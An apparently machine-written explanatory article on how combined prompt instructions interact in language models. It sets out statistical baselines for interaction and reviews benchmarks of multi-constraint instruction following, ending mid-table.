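# Non-additive effects of combined instructions on language model safety behavior

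## What counts as a non-additive effect

A combination of instructions has a non-additive effect on a language model when the result differs from the sum of the instructions' separate effects. Companies that deploy these models steer them largely with instructions in ordinary language. Suppose a pharmacy chain's prompt for a customer assistant tells the model to act as a friendly pharmacist, to give every answer in JSON (a structured format that other software can read) with no more than 80 words of text, and never to state a dose for a prescription medicine. The chain can test the persona, the format and the safety rule one at a time. The combined effect is non-additive if the full prompt changes the model's behavior by more or less than the effects measured in those tests add up to.

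Predicting the effect of combined instructions from the results for each instruction alone requires a rule for combining those results. The rule's prediction is the baseline, and an interaction is the difference between the observed effect of the combination and that baseline. Several reasonable rules exist, and their baselines sometimes differ by 20 percentage points, so a claim that two instructions interact means little without the baseline used.

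### Prompts, constraints, personas and refusal

The system prompt holds the developer's or operator's instructions and comes before the user's message. The pharmacy's whole text would go in the system prompt, and the customer would type only the question.

A constraint is one checkable requirement on the model's answer, such as a word limit or a ban on a topic. The pharmacy prompt contains three constraints, which require the answer to be valid JSON, use at most 80 words, and include no prescription doses. The isolated rate is how often a model meets a constraint when it is the only one in the prompt, and the loaded rate is how often the model meets the same constraint when others are present. The joint success rate is the share of answers that meet every constraint in the prompt.

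A persona is text that assigns the model or its user a role or identity. Examples are the friendly pharmacist and a line telling the model that its user is a schoolchild. A checker can't mark a persona alone as right or wrong, so its effect has to be measured another way, such as by accuracy or refusal. Usage varies, and *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) applies "prompt constraint" to any instruction that restricts or shapes the output beyond the task itself, including personas and urgent wording as well as formats.

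A refusal is an answer that declines the request. Developers want models to refuse harmful requests, but refusing a harmless one is a mistake. Harmful compliance is an answer that gives the harmful help requested. The two rates may not add up to 100%, because a model can also misunderstand the request or give a useless answer, so an instruction that lowers refusal by ten percentage points may raise harmful compliance by much less.

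### Adding effects in percentage points

To test whether two instructions interact, an experimenter needs four prompts: one with neither instruction, one with each alone, and one with both. This is the smallest factorial experiment, a design that varies several factors and tests every combination of their levels. Here the factors are the two instructions, and each has two levels, absent and present. Y₀₀ is the outcome with neither instruction, Y₁₀ the outcome with only the first, Y₀₁ the outcome with only the second, and Y₁₁ the outcome with both.

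The additive baseline assumes that each instruction shifts the outcome by the same amount whatever else the prompt contains:

expected Y₁₁ = Y₁₀ + Y₀₁ − Y₀₀

Subtracting this from the observed Y₁₁ gives the two-way interaction contrast:

Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses the same contrast for the risk of disease under two exposures. The contrast can be regrouped as (Y₁₁ − Y₀₁) − (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀), which is the effect of one instruction when the other is present minus its effect when the other is absent.

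Suppose a model refuses 98% of a set of harmful requests with no added framing and 90% with either of two framings alone. Each framing lowers the refusal rate by eight points, so the additive baseline for both together is 90 + 90 − 98 = 82%. If the model refuses 62% with both framings, the contrast is 62 − 82 = −20 points.

An average effect can hide a non-additive one. In the example, a framing causes a drop of 8 points alone and 28 points when combined with the other framing. The average is 18 points, which doesn't describe either situation. Clinical researchers often test two treatments in one factorial trial so that every patient counts toward both comparisons, but Walter and Belo (2023) warn in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* that the averaged comparison can mislead if the treatments interact. Jadhav and colleagues avoid this averaging by defining their baseline with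 effects measured in isolation.

### Adding effects in log-odds

Percentages have a floor and a ceiling, and sums of percentage-point effects ignore both. If refusal is 40% at the start and 15% with either of two instructions, the additive baseline for the pair is −10%, which is impossible. Statisticians commonly deal with this by moving to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), a scale on which probabilities near 0 and 1 stretch out and no limit exists in either direction. With L(p) for the log-odds of p, the baseline is

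expected L(Y₁₁) = L(Y₁₀) + L(Y₀₁) − L(Y₀₀)

A refusal rate of 98% has log-odds of about 3.89, and 90% has about 2.20, so each framing subtracts about 1.69. Subtracting that twice from 3.89 leaves about 0.50, which converts back to about 62%. The observed 62% is therefore a 20-point interaction in percentage points but no interaction in log-odds. If the model had refused 75% of the doubly framed requests, the result would be 7 points below the additive baseline and 13 points above the log-odds one. Two analysts could then report interactions of opposite sign from the same four numbers, depending on the scale they used.

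How much the two baselines disagree depends mostly on where the rates lie. Two drops of eight points that start from 70% instead of 98% give an additive baseline of 54% and a log-odds baseline of 53%. The choice of scale hardly matters in the middle of the range, but it can determine whether an effect counts as non-additive near 100%, where a model that almost always refuses harmful requests starts. Jadhav and colleagues work in percentage points, while *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (An, Song and colleagues, 2026) fits its factorial prompt experiment in log-odds, so the two works measure different quantities when they report an interaction.

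The same applies outside language models. VanderWeele and Knol give lung cancer risks of 0.11% for people exposed to neither asbestos nor smoking, 0.67% for asbestos alone, 0.95% for smoking alone and 4.50% for both. The additive contrast is +2.99 percentage points, so the two exposures together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. But the interaction is negative on ratio scales, because the risk ratio for both exposures is only 0.78 times the product of the separate risk ratios, and the corresponding figure for odds ratios is 0.80.

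They also report that if both factors have some effect, a zero interaction in risk differences implies a nonzero interaction in risk ratios, and vice versa, so any headline about interactions should be treated with caution. When the additive contrast is zero, Y₁₀ × Y₀₁ − Y₁₁ × Y₀₀ equals (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀)(Y₀₁ − Y₀₀), the product of the two separate effects, which is zero only if one of the effects is zero. Effects can be additive in both percentage points and log-odds, as with rates of 20%, 50%, 50% and 80%, but this requires a symmetry that real data rarely have.

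Ratios have another problem in work on refusal, because the baseline depends on whether the analyst counts refusals or non-refusals. In the running example, each framing multiplies the refusal rate by 0.92, which gives a baseline of 83% refusal for the pair. But each framing also multiplies the non-refusal rate by five, from 2% to 10%, which gives a baseline of 50% non-refusal, and so 50% refusal. The log-odds baseline is 62% refusal either way.

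### The product baseline for joint success

Those baselines follow one outcome across different prompts. A prompt with several constraints raises another question, about several outcomes in one answer: how often does the model get everything right? If the constraints fail independently of one another, the joint success rate is the product of their separate rates:

expected joint success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

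If a model meets each of ten constraints 95% of the time, independently of the others, it should meet all ten in only about 60% of its answers, because the rates multiply. A low joint success rate on a long prompt is therefore not, by itself, evidence of interaction.

The comparison with independence depends on which separate rates are multiplied. Suppose the pharmacy's model has isolated rates of 95% for JSON, 90% for length and 98% for the dose rule, which give a product of 84%. With all three constraints in the prompt, the loaded rates are 90%, 80% and 95%, with a product of 68%, and the joint success rate is 72%. Joint success is 12 points below the product of the isolated rates because each constraint is harder to meet alongside the others. It is about 4 points above the product of the loaded rates because failures tend to occur in the same answers. Both comparisons are correct, and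 readers can't separate the two effects if a study reports only one product. Given those loaded rates, joint success could range from 65%, if no answer failed more than one constraint, to 80%, if every other failure occurred in an answer that was already too long.

Pooling tasks of unequal difficulty can also produce an apparent departure from independence. Suppose a model meets each of two constraints every time on easy tasks and 60% of the time on hard ones, with the two outcomes independent within each group. If half the tasks are easy, the model meets each constraint 80% of the time overall, so the product baseline is 64%. The actual joint success rate is 68%, because all the failures fall on the hard tasks and not because the constraints interact.

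### Three instructions and interaction order

With three instructions the experimenter can ask whether an interaction between two of them changes when the third appears. The three-way contrast is the difference between two two-way contrasts, one with the third instruction present and one with it absent:

(Y₁₁₁ − Y₁₀₁ − Y₀₁₁ + Y₀₀₁) − (Y₁₁₀ − Y₁₀₀ − Y₀₁₀ + Y₀₀₀)

It is easy to confuse this with the total departure from additivity, which compares the full combination with the three separate effects and skips the pairs:

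Y₁₁₁ − Y₁₀₀ − Y₀₁₀ − Y₀₀₁ + 2Y₀₀₀

Katsoulis and Bamia (2020), in *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors*, show that the total departure from additivity is the three-way contrast plus the three two-way contrasts, each measured with the third factor absent. Jadhav and colleagues call their measure a three-way interaction term, but it is the total departure, so a large value may come entirely from the two-way contrasts.

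As a hypothetical example, suppose that three instructions each have the same effect on the refusal rate, and that each pair of them has the same effect as any other pair.

| Instructions present | Observed refusal | Additive baseline | Log-odds baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | – | – |
| Any one | 95% | – | – |
| Any two | 88% | 92% | 88% |
| All three | 74% | 89% | 74% |

The total departure from additivity is −15 percentage points. Each of the three pairs contributes −4, and the three-way contrast contributes the remaining −3. Someone who had tested every pair would have predicted all but those last 3 points.

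Pairwise interactions can also have the opposite sign from the total non-additive effect. Katsoulis and Bamia followed mortality among 15,903 Greek women and looked at smoking, obesity and low adherence to a Mediterranean diet. On a relative-risk version of the additive scale, the joint effect of all three factors exceeded the sum of their separate effects by 1.20. The three-way term was 1.98, and every two-way term with the third factor absent was negative. The total excess and the two-way terms were not statistically significant, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the arithmetic than as evidence about diet. The two-way and three-way terms can even cancel out, leaving a total excess of zero.

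For n factors, the contrast alternates signs in the same way. It adds the rate for the full combination, subtracts the rates for all combinations that lack one factor, adds those for all that lack two, and so on. This takes 2ⁿ prompts, and the standard error grows with every factor. With 100 independent answers per prompt and rates near 50%, the standard error is 5 points for each rate, 10 for the two-way contrast, and 14 for the three-way contrast. So a small study that finds no three-way interaction has usually ruled out only a very large one.

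Interaction order is the largest number of factors that must be considered together to predict the outcome. The order is one if the factors' separate effects are enough, and two if the effects of pairs are enough. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo) explains why this number matters to software testers: if each fault needs only a few settings to coincide, tests that cover every small group of settings will find all the faults. The paper gives the example of a microwave oven controller that fails when the power is high and the time is 20 minutes, which testing all pairs of settings would expose.

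Order also depends on the scale. The refusal rates in the table have order three in percentage points but, after rounding, order one in log-odds. Each instruction subtracts about 0.95 from the log-odds, which is enough to predict every row. A statement that only small groups of instructions interact is therefore incomplete without the scale.

### Interactions that no rescaling removes

Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. Some interactions are not removable and remain on any scale.

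Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered a memory experiment in which the chance of correct recall falls faster in one condition than in another, and asked whether forgetting is really faster there. He drew four possible curves linking the quality of the stored information to the chance of a correct response. Two of them preserved the interaction, a third erased it and the fourth reversed it. Loftus argued that a researcher who knows only that better information means better recall can interpret only crossover interactions, in which the order of the conditions under one factor depends on the level of the other. The same limit applies even if the researcher also knows that the curve is S-shaped, as the log-odds curve is.

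Two instructions are additive on a rescaled outcome only if each has the same rescaled effect whether or not the other is present. The permitted rescalings stretch or squeeze the outcome but keep the order of any two values. So if a persona raises refusal in a plain prompt and lowers it in a prompt that also requires JSON, it will still do so after any permitted rescaling, and the two instructions cannot be additive.

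Suppose refusal is 90% with neither instruction, 95% with the persona, 85% with the JSON format and 70% with both. The persona raises refusal by 5 points without the JSON format but lowers it by 15 points with it. Because the effect changes sign, no order-preserving rescaling of the refusal rate can remove the interaction. The format lowers refusal both without the persona (by 5 points) and with it (by 25), so anyone who checked only the format's effect for a change of sign would miss the reversal.

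Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, add a borderline class of interactions, in which one factor has no effect at one level of the other. Strictly, rescaling can't remove these interactions either, but that claim depends on showing that the effect is exactly zero, and tests near the ceiling have little power to detect small effects. The same caution applies to refusal experiments. If a persona leaves refusal at 99% in a plain prompt and cuts it from 90% to 70% in a formatted one, the interaction looks impossible to remove by rescaling, but a small effect in the plain prompt could easily have gone undetected. In log-odds, a fall from 99.9% to 99% is as large as a fall from 91% to 50%.

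Clear crossovers may be uncommon. Wagenmakers and colleagues classed only 4 of the 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* as nonremovable. One journal in one field is weak evidence about prompts, but it suggests that a large share of the interactions reported in a literature can depend on the scale.

Factors with three or more levels allow a further check, which Loftus takes from measurement theory. Suppose one factor has levels p, q and r, the other has levels a, b and c, and rb is the outcome when r is combined with b. If rb exceeds qc and qa exceeds pb, then ra must exceed pc on any additive scale, because adding the two inequalities cancels the shared terms. In one of his examples, rb is 0.70 and qc is 0.65, and qa is 0.45 and pb is 0.35, but ra is only 0.50 while pc is 0.55. No rescaling can make that table additive, even though no effect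 in it changes sign.

### Choosing a scale

Not every removable interaction is an artefact. Berrington de González and Cox point out that counting only reversals would miss interesting and important cases, and that a transformation is of little use if nobody can interpret the new scale. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan tie the choice of scale to the decision at hand. In their simulated company, a mentoring program cuts the yearly chance of quitting from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff. The program prevents far more resignations per person on site, but in log-odds it works better for remote staff, with a drop of 1.46 against 0.59. A firm that wants to keep as many people as possible this year should look at the probabilities. If it expects the unusual quitting rate on site to fade, it has reason to look at the log-odds,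 which stand in for an underlying inclination to quit.

The same reasoning applies to refusal. An operator who expects 10,000 harmful requests a month needs to know how many the model will fail to refuse. The difference between 82% and 62% is 2,000 requests, whether or not an additive model in log-odds predicts it, so percentage points are the right unit for that purpose. Log-odds are more useful to a researcher who wants to apply a result to a model with a different starting rate, provided that there is something like a single underlying tendency to refuse and that instructions shift it by constant amounts. That hypothesis may be false. Rohrer and Arslan advise reporting results on every scale that has a plausible justification. For a pair of instructions, the four raw rates are enough, since a reader can compute the contrast on either scale from them.

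## Benchmarks that raise the number of instructions

In every benchmark that combines constraints in one prompt, the rate at which models satisfy all of them falls as constraints are added. Some of this drop would occur even if each constraint were followed independently, because the individual success rates multiply. Only a gap between the joint success rate and the product of the rates measured for each constraint alone needs further explanation. Lower success on each constraint when others are present pushes the joint rate below that product, while failures that cluster in the same responses push it above.

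### Isolated rates against loaded rates

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki et al., 2025) makes the cleanest comparison, because it keeps the task the same while the number of constraints grows. Its ManyIFEval benchmark adds one to ten constraints to 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about sleep. The constraints come from 15 types, including length limits, required and forbidden words, letter case and bullet points. A second benchmark, StyleMBPP, adds one to six style rules to 500 short Python problems. Both benchmarks combine only constraints that a single answer can satisfy together, and a program checks each constraint. At ten constraints, the program passed 21% of GPT-4o's answers, while GPT-4o, acting as the judge, passed 66%.

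They then predicted joint success with two versions of the product baseline. One multiplied the isolated rates, and the other multiplied the loaded rates, measured with the same number of constraints in the prompt. They took the rates from one part of the data and tested the predictions on another part with different tasks. The errors below are average absolute differences in the joint success rate across six models, so 0.34 means 34 percentage points.

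| Constraints in the prompt | Error with isolated rates | Error with loaded rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (writing) | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 10 (writing) | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 3 (code) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 6 (code) | 0.31 | 0.01 |

Absolute error doesn't show whether a prediction was too high or too low, but the raw rates show that predictions from isolated rates are too high. GPT-4o's isolated rates range from 62% for one kind of character count to 100% for a ban on commas. Multiplying the rates for ten constraints of typical difficulty from that list gives an expected joint success rate of 34%, but only 21% of the ten-constraint answers met all ten. The exact expectation depends on how often each type appeared. GPT-4o's average isolated rate in the benchmark itself was 94%, and the tenth power of that is 54%, also well above 21%. With ten constraints present, GPT-4o met each one 85% of the time on average,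 and 0.85 to the tenth power is 20%, close to the observed rate.

The same calculation works for most of the other models:

| Model | Average isolated rate | Average loaded rate at ten | Loaded rate to the tenth power | Joint success at ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 20% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96% | 92% | 43% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 6% | 2% |
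| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 92% | 43% | 38% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 100% | 98% | 82% | 78% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B satisfy constraints at the same average rate when each constraint is tested alone, but when all ten are combined, Claude satisfies every one in nearly half its answers and Qwen almost never does. Claude's average rate per constraint is only two percentage points lower in the combined test, but that reduces its expected rate of satisfying all ten from 60% to 48%.

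So in these data the excess fall comes mostly from lower loaded rates, and clustering of failures adds little. There are two reasons not to overinterpret the 0.02 error. First, an operator can learn the loaded rates only by running the combined prompts, which also reveals the joint success rate, so the product of loaded rates explains a result after the fact but doesn't forecast it from the parts. Second, three of the six models were small and had joint success of 4% or less at ten constraints, where any baseline close to zero will have a small absolute error.

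### A collapse caused by one rule

In the code benchmark, every six-rule prompt contains the same six rules, so the mix of constraints can't skew the comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's joint success fell from 96% with one rule to 1% with all six, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 97% to 13%.

Most of that drop comes from a single rule, which limits each line to 79 characters. When it was the only rule, Gemini met it 99% of the time and Claude 97%. With the other five rules present, the rates were 20% and 2%. Harada and colleagues report that Claude's success rate per rule averaged 80% with all six present, so the other five rules averaged about 96%. Multiplying those five rates by the 2% gives a joint success rate just under 2%, close to the 1% observed. The same calculation for Gemini gives about 15%, against 13% observed. The joint rates alone don't show that both models handled five of the six rules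 well.

By contrast, GPT-4o's isolated success rates for the six rules multiply to 68.4%, and its joint success rate was 68%. For that model and that set of rules, the isolated tests accurately predicted the combined result, with no sign of an interaction.

Harada and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each model's results, using only the number of constraints as input. The regression assumes that each added constraint lowers the log-odds of satisfying all of them by the same amount. Its average error was 0.02 at ten writing constraints and 0.05 at six code rules. Adding inputs for which constraints were present improved accuracy only slightly, with errors of 0.02 and 0.03. About 500 writing answers or 300 code answers were enough to fit the count-only regression.

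But the regression predicted much less well beyond the range it was fitted to. When fitted to prompts with up to five writing constraints, it missed joint success at ten by 0.15 on average. The error fell to 0.09 with data up to seven constraints and 0.03 with data up to nine. In the code benchmark, a regression fitted to prompts with up to three rules missed the six-rule result by 0.14, and its predictions correlated only weakly with the outcomes across models (0.28). A regression on the count predicts the average over the combinations the benchmark sampled. It can be accurate even if some combinations are disastrous and others harmless, so its accuracy is poor evidence that constraints don't interact.

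### A harder task or a limit of the model

A rule's loaded rate can be lower because the other rules make it harder to follow, even if the model hasn't lost track of it. Kutomanov (2026) makes this point in *Instruction Capacity* using the line-length rule. All the constraints apply to one text, so each new one narrows the set of acceptable answers and can make the others harder to meet. One of the six code rules requires an MIT License notice, and long lines of legal text may be what breaks the 79-character limit, though Harada and colleagues don't identify the cause. A careful human programmer would also find six rules harder to follow than one. The fall from 97% to 2% combines this added difficulty with any limit on how many rules the model can apply, and the data can't show how much is due to each.

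Kutomanov's remedy is a task in which the rules can't interfere with one another. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another. Each rule affects only its own words, and a program computes the right answer in advance. Capacity is the number of rules at which the model still makes a given share of the replacements correctly. GPT-4o mini's capacity at a 95% success rate was 37 or 38 rules, based on 642,430 replacements across 2,958 requests. At the full replacement density, it was 18 or 19.

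This is good evidence that performance can fall with the number of rules even when the rules don't compete for the same text. But it comes from one small model, and nobody has yet shown how a word replacement compares with, say, a tone requirement. The 95% is also an average, so if a text used each of 37 rules once and errors were independent, the model would get the whole text right only about 15% of the time.

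### Whether failures are independent

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, ran a much larger test in August 2026, with 15 models and 36 types of constraint, one to twelve at a time. The types include exact word counts, avoiding a letter, putting sentences in alphabetical order and solving small logic puzzles. Averaged over the models, the rate at which a constraint is met with k constraints in the prompt follows a simple curve:

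average rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each added constraint thus reduces the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the curve to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 points. At eight constraints, the average rate is 41% and joint success is 5.7%. Joint success first drops below half at seven constraints for the best model, GPT-5.5, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

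The averages don't support Vasileva's conclusion that failures are nearly independent and that joint success is therefore roughly the product of the separate rates. If a model met each of eight constraints independently 40.7% of the time, it would meet all eight in about 0.075% of its answers. The observed rate is 5.7%, more than 70 times as high.

Much of the discrepancy comes from averaging over very different models. With eight constraints, GPT-5.5 met each one 80% of the time and Kimi K2.6 only 15%. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives 1.5%, and three quarters of that comes from GPT-5.5. Because the curve averages across models, its rates can't be multiplied as if they came from a single model.

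The remaining gap between 1.5% and 5.7% probably exists because failures are concentrated in some answers. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts that they failed, and a refusal usually breaks many constraints at once. Failures may also be concentrated because some models left out the tags that were supposed to mark the final answer, so the program checked their reasoning along with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of its responses. Differences in difficulty between constraints can't easily explain the gap, because unequal rates have a lower product than equal rates with the same average.

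A model that fails a prompt once also tends to fail it again. When Vasileva gave three models five tries at each prompt, the share of prompts with at least one perfect answer rose by at most 22 to 24 points, whereas independent tries would have raised it by 51 to 54. Part of this gap may come from pooling prompts that are hard for a model overall with prompts that are easy for it.

Vasileva's main evidence for independence is that failures on pairs of constraints have an average correlation of only 0.067. But eight constraints form 28 pairs, and weak correlations across all of them can raise the joint success rate well above what independence predicts. Suppose a model meets each constraint 40.7% of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.067. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from answer to answer, then gives a joint success rate of about 0.5%, six times the rate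 under independence.

Vasileva defines synergy as the amount by which joint success exceeds the independence baseline. It falls from 26 points with one constraint in the prompt to about 1 point with twelve. But with one constraint, joint success is the same as the success rate for that constraint, so synergy should be exactly zero. The observed rate there is 70.7%, which implies a baseline of about 44%, close to the 42.8% rate over prompts of all lengths. The baseline therefore seems to use rates pooled across prompts with different numbers of constraints. If so, the large synergy in short prompts mostly reflects that constraints are easier to meet in short prompts, and has nothing to do with constraints helping one another. Vasileva also describes it as an artefact of base rates and not a strategy of the models.

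### How solid the decay curve is

To check whether longer prompts contained harder constraints, Vasileva compared the constraints' isolated difficulty at each k and found no significant variation. Prompts made of easy constraints started at 94% joint success and those made of hard ones at 44%, but both had fallen to nearly the same low rate by five or six constraints. The order of constraints was random and had little effect. These controls make it fairly clear that loaded rates fall as the number of constraints rises. However, the longest prompts come from a restricted set, because the generator rejected about 32% of random combinations as contradictory at four constraints and about 98% at twelve.

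The average is smooth, but results vary a lot across models and types of constraint. Claude 4.7 Opus met 79% of constraints given one at a time and 85% given three at a time, so compliance can rise when constraints are added. With eleven constraints, it met only 27%. Relative to its starting rate, compliance fell twice as fast for constraints on the structure of the text, such as exact word or sentence counts, as for constraints on which words or letters appear. Compliance with bans on a particular word hardly fell.

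Part of the decay also comes from the limit on how much text a model may produce. For most models, the limit was 4,096 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. When Vasileva raised it to 16,384 for Claude 4.7 Opus, the model moved from tenth place to second. With each added constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 73% of its rate in the original setup and 88% with a larger limit.

Attempts to reduce the decline had modest results. Asking three models to plan before answering made no consistent difference. Having a model check and revise its own answer added 3.7 points for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but nothing for Claude 4.7 Opus. With five tries per prompt, a model could handle one or two more constraints before joint success fell below half.

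### Longer lists of rules

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules. Five rules, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence, were always present. The rest required or banned particular words. The table gives the share of answers that met every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
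| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

Eliav didn't measure isolated rates, but the results at ten rules can stand in for them. For Claude Sonnet 5, this estimate assumes that the five word rules caused all the failures at ten rules. If word rules had stayed equally easy and failed independently, the 35 in the 40-rule prompt would have left 64% of answers perfect, but only 24% were. At 80 rules the expected figure is 38%, but none of the 160 answers was perfect. The expected figures would be higher still if the five permanent rules caused some of the failures at ten rules. Multiplication alone therefore doesn't account for the fall in this newer model either.

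Kutomanov's objection is fairly strong here, because fitting dozens of required words into a short essay is hard for anyone. How the rules were presented mattered less than how many there were. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's average rate at 160 rules by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini's by 8.7. No text format was reliably best, although Gemini did far worse with 40 rules written as prose than with 40 written as plain lines.

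IFScale, a 2025 benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, raises the number of instructions further, with business reports that must include 10 to 500 specified words. According to Kutomanov, the best of the 20 models tested included 68% of the words when the list had 500. As the list grew, the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed almost flawless up to a certain length and then declined quickly, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined linearly, and GPT-4o dropped steeply at first. These results are average loaded rates. Joint success is of little use as a measure at this scale, since a model would have to include each word 99.9% of the time to get all 500 into even 60% of its reports.

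*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) also reports average loaded rates, for stacks of up to 20 instructions drawn from a set of 22. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini all had rates of about 96% with one instruction and 82% to 85% with five. With 20, Sonnet followed 60% of the instructions, Gemini 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. These figures are for requests for advice. GPT-5-mini did about as badly on maths problems, at 21%, but on coding tasks it reached 44% and tied with Sonnet. Its weakness with long lists therefore depends on the task, which a single decay curve per model would not show.

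These curves aren't directly comparable with the ones above, because Anand and Chattaraj drew the stacks at random and kept the contradictory ones. Fifteen pairs of the 22 instructions contradict each other, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. Any stack of 20 must contain at least one of those pairs, so joint success at that size is zero for any model. Those contradictions still allow a response to satisfy 16 to 18 of the 20 instructions, so they cap the average rate at 80% to 90%. That cap explains some of the loss, but far from all of GPT-5-mini's.

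Anand and Chattaraj also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the stack as an organized checklist with rules for which instruction takes priority in a conflict. Over stacks of 8 to 20 instructions, this raised GPT-5-mini's rate by 11 points and Gemini's by 3, but had no reliable effect on Sonnet's. Padding or reordering the prompt instead barely helped the two weaker models. The loaded rate can therefore depend on how the same constraints are written, at least for weaker models.

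### Load from other tasks

Adding unrelated tasks to a prompt can also make models less likely to meet a constraint. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) added work such as trivia questions or school-level maths problems to 90 writing prompts with a formatting constraint. With nothing added, three models met the constraint 86% to 89% of the time. With five maths problems added, the rates fell to 67% for o4-mini, 72% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 70% for Llama-3.3-70B. The decline wasn't steady, since DeepSeek did better with three problems than with one.

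Compliance fell most for requirements that apply at the end of an answer. DeepSeek's rate for ending with a set phrase fell by 50 points after a single maths problem was added, while compliance with bans on particular words stayed near 100%. The individual figures are rough because there were only six prompts per type, but Vasileva's result for a banned word agrees with them. A ban is often easy to follow because most answers would not have used the word anyway.

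In a smaller experiment, Mittal varied both kinds of load together. With five constraints, o4-mini's joint success was 55% without maths problems and 33% with three of them. Llama's fell from 95% to 75%, and DeepSeek's was 65% in both cases. Mittal describes the two loads as additive, but ten prompts per condition and a single run are too little data to distinguish an additive pattern from a multiplicative one or from a modest interaction.

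Two of Mittal's more striking results are hard to interpret. A prompt that stated the constraint prominently and repeated a reminder at the end raised single-constraint rates to between 90% and 100%, but it also dropped the original writing task, so the models had less to do. The fall in o4-mini's maths accuracy from 93% to 27%, attributed to formatting constraints, compares one problem without a constraint to three problems with one. There is no figure for three problems without a constraint, and accuracy with five problems was 54%.

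### Models and constraints covered

| Work | Constraints in a prompt | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Harada and colleagues | 1–10 in writing, 1–6 in code | 2024 to early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini |
| IFScale | 10–500 required words | Up to the 2025 generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Mittal | 1–5, plus other tasks | o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B |
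| Kutomanov | Word replacements | GPT-4o mini |
| Anand and Chattaraj | 1–20 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Vasileva | 1–12 | 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus |
| Eliav | 10–160 | Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, two Qwen models |

None of these benchmarks covers a model released in autumn 2026, and the absolute rates are probably out of date. In Harada and colleagues' data, the rate of meeting all ten constraints at once rises from 21% for GPT-4o to 78% for o3-mini at high reasoning effort. The gap between success rates for constraints given alone and constraints given together seems more likely to persist. GPT-5.5 met 98% of Vasileva's constraints when they were given alone and 80% when there were eight.

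Nearly all the constraints in these benchmarks concern the form of an answer, because a program can reliably check a word count or a banned letter. Vasileva excluded anything that requires a judgment of meaning, such as tone or factual accuracy, and Anand and Chattaraj warn against reading a high follow rate as a sign of safety. A rule against stating prescription doses differs from a ban on a word because a model can break it without using any particular word. Vasileva's benchmark also counts refusing a satisfiable prompt as a failure to follow instructions, whereas scoring a safety test requires judging whether the model should have refused.

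## Tests of instructions two at a time

Two of the 2026 benchmarks described above also looked at pairs of constraints, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other. Anand and Chattaraj found dozens of pairs that a model follows together far less often than its results on each constraint alone would predict. Vasileva considers failures nearly independent and concluded that choosing constraints carefully can't prevent the collapse in joint success.

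### A map of 231 pairs

Anand and Chattaraj tested all 231 pairs of their 22 constraints on three models. They defined the interaction in each pair as the joint success rate minus the product of the two constraints' success rates in isolation, so a negative value is a conflict and a positive value is a synergy. They counted only interactions that remained significant after a correction for testing many pairs.

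The 15 contradictory pairs are impossible to satisfy, so failures on them provide no information about the model. Nine combine valid JSON with a rule such as a Markdown header or a bulleted list. Three combine all-lowercase text with a required phrase that starts with a capital, two combine a code block around the whole answer with a required opening or closing line, and the last is the pair of word limits mentioned earlier. Some pairs are impossible only because of their wording. For example, an "assumptions" field inside the JSON could serve as the assumptions section, but the checking program looks for a Markdown header.

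The other 216 pairs are satisfiable. A behavioral conflict is a satisfiable pair for which a model follows both instructions significantly less often than the baseline predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 26 conflicts (12%), Gemini 2.5 Flash had 34, and GPT-5-mini had 23. The table shows five of Sonnet's ten strongest conflicts.

| Pair | Isolated rates | Product baseline | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
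| Valid JSON; first line of at most 10 words | 100%, 100% | 100% | 0% |
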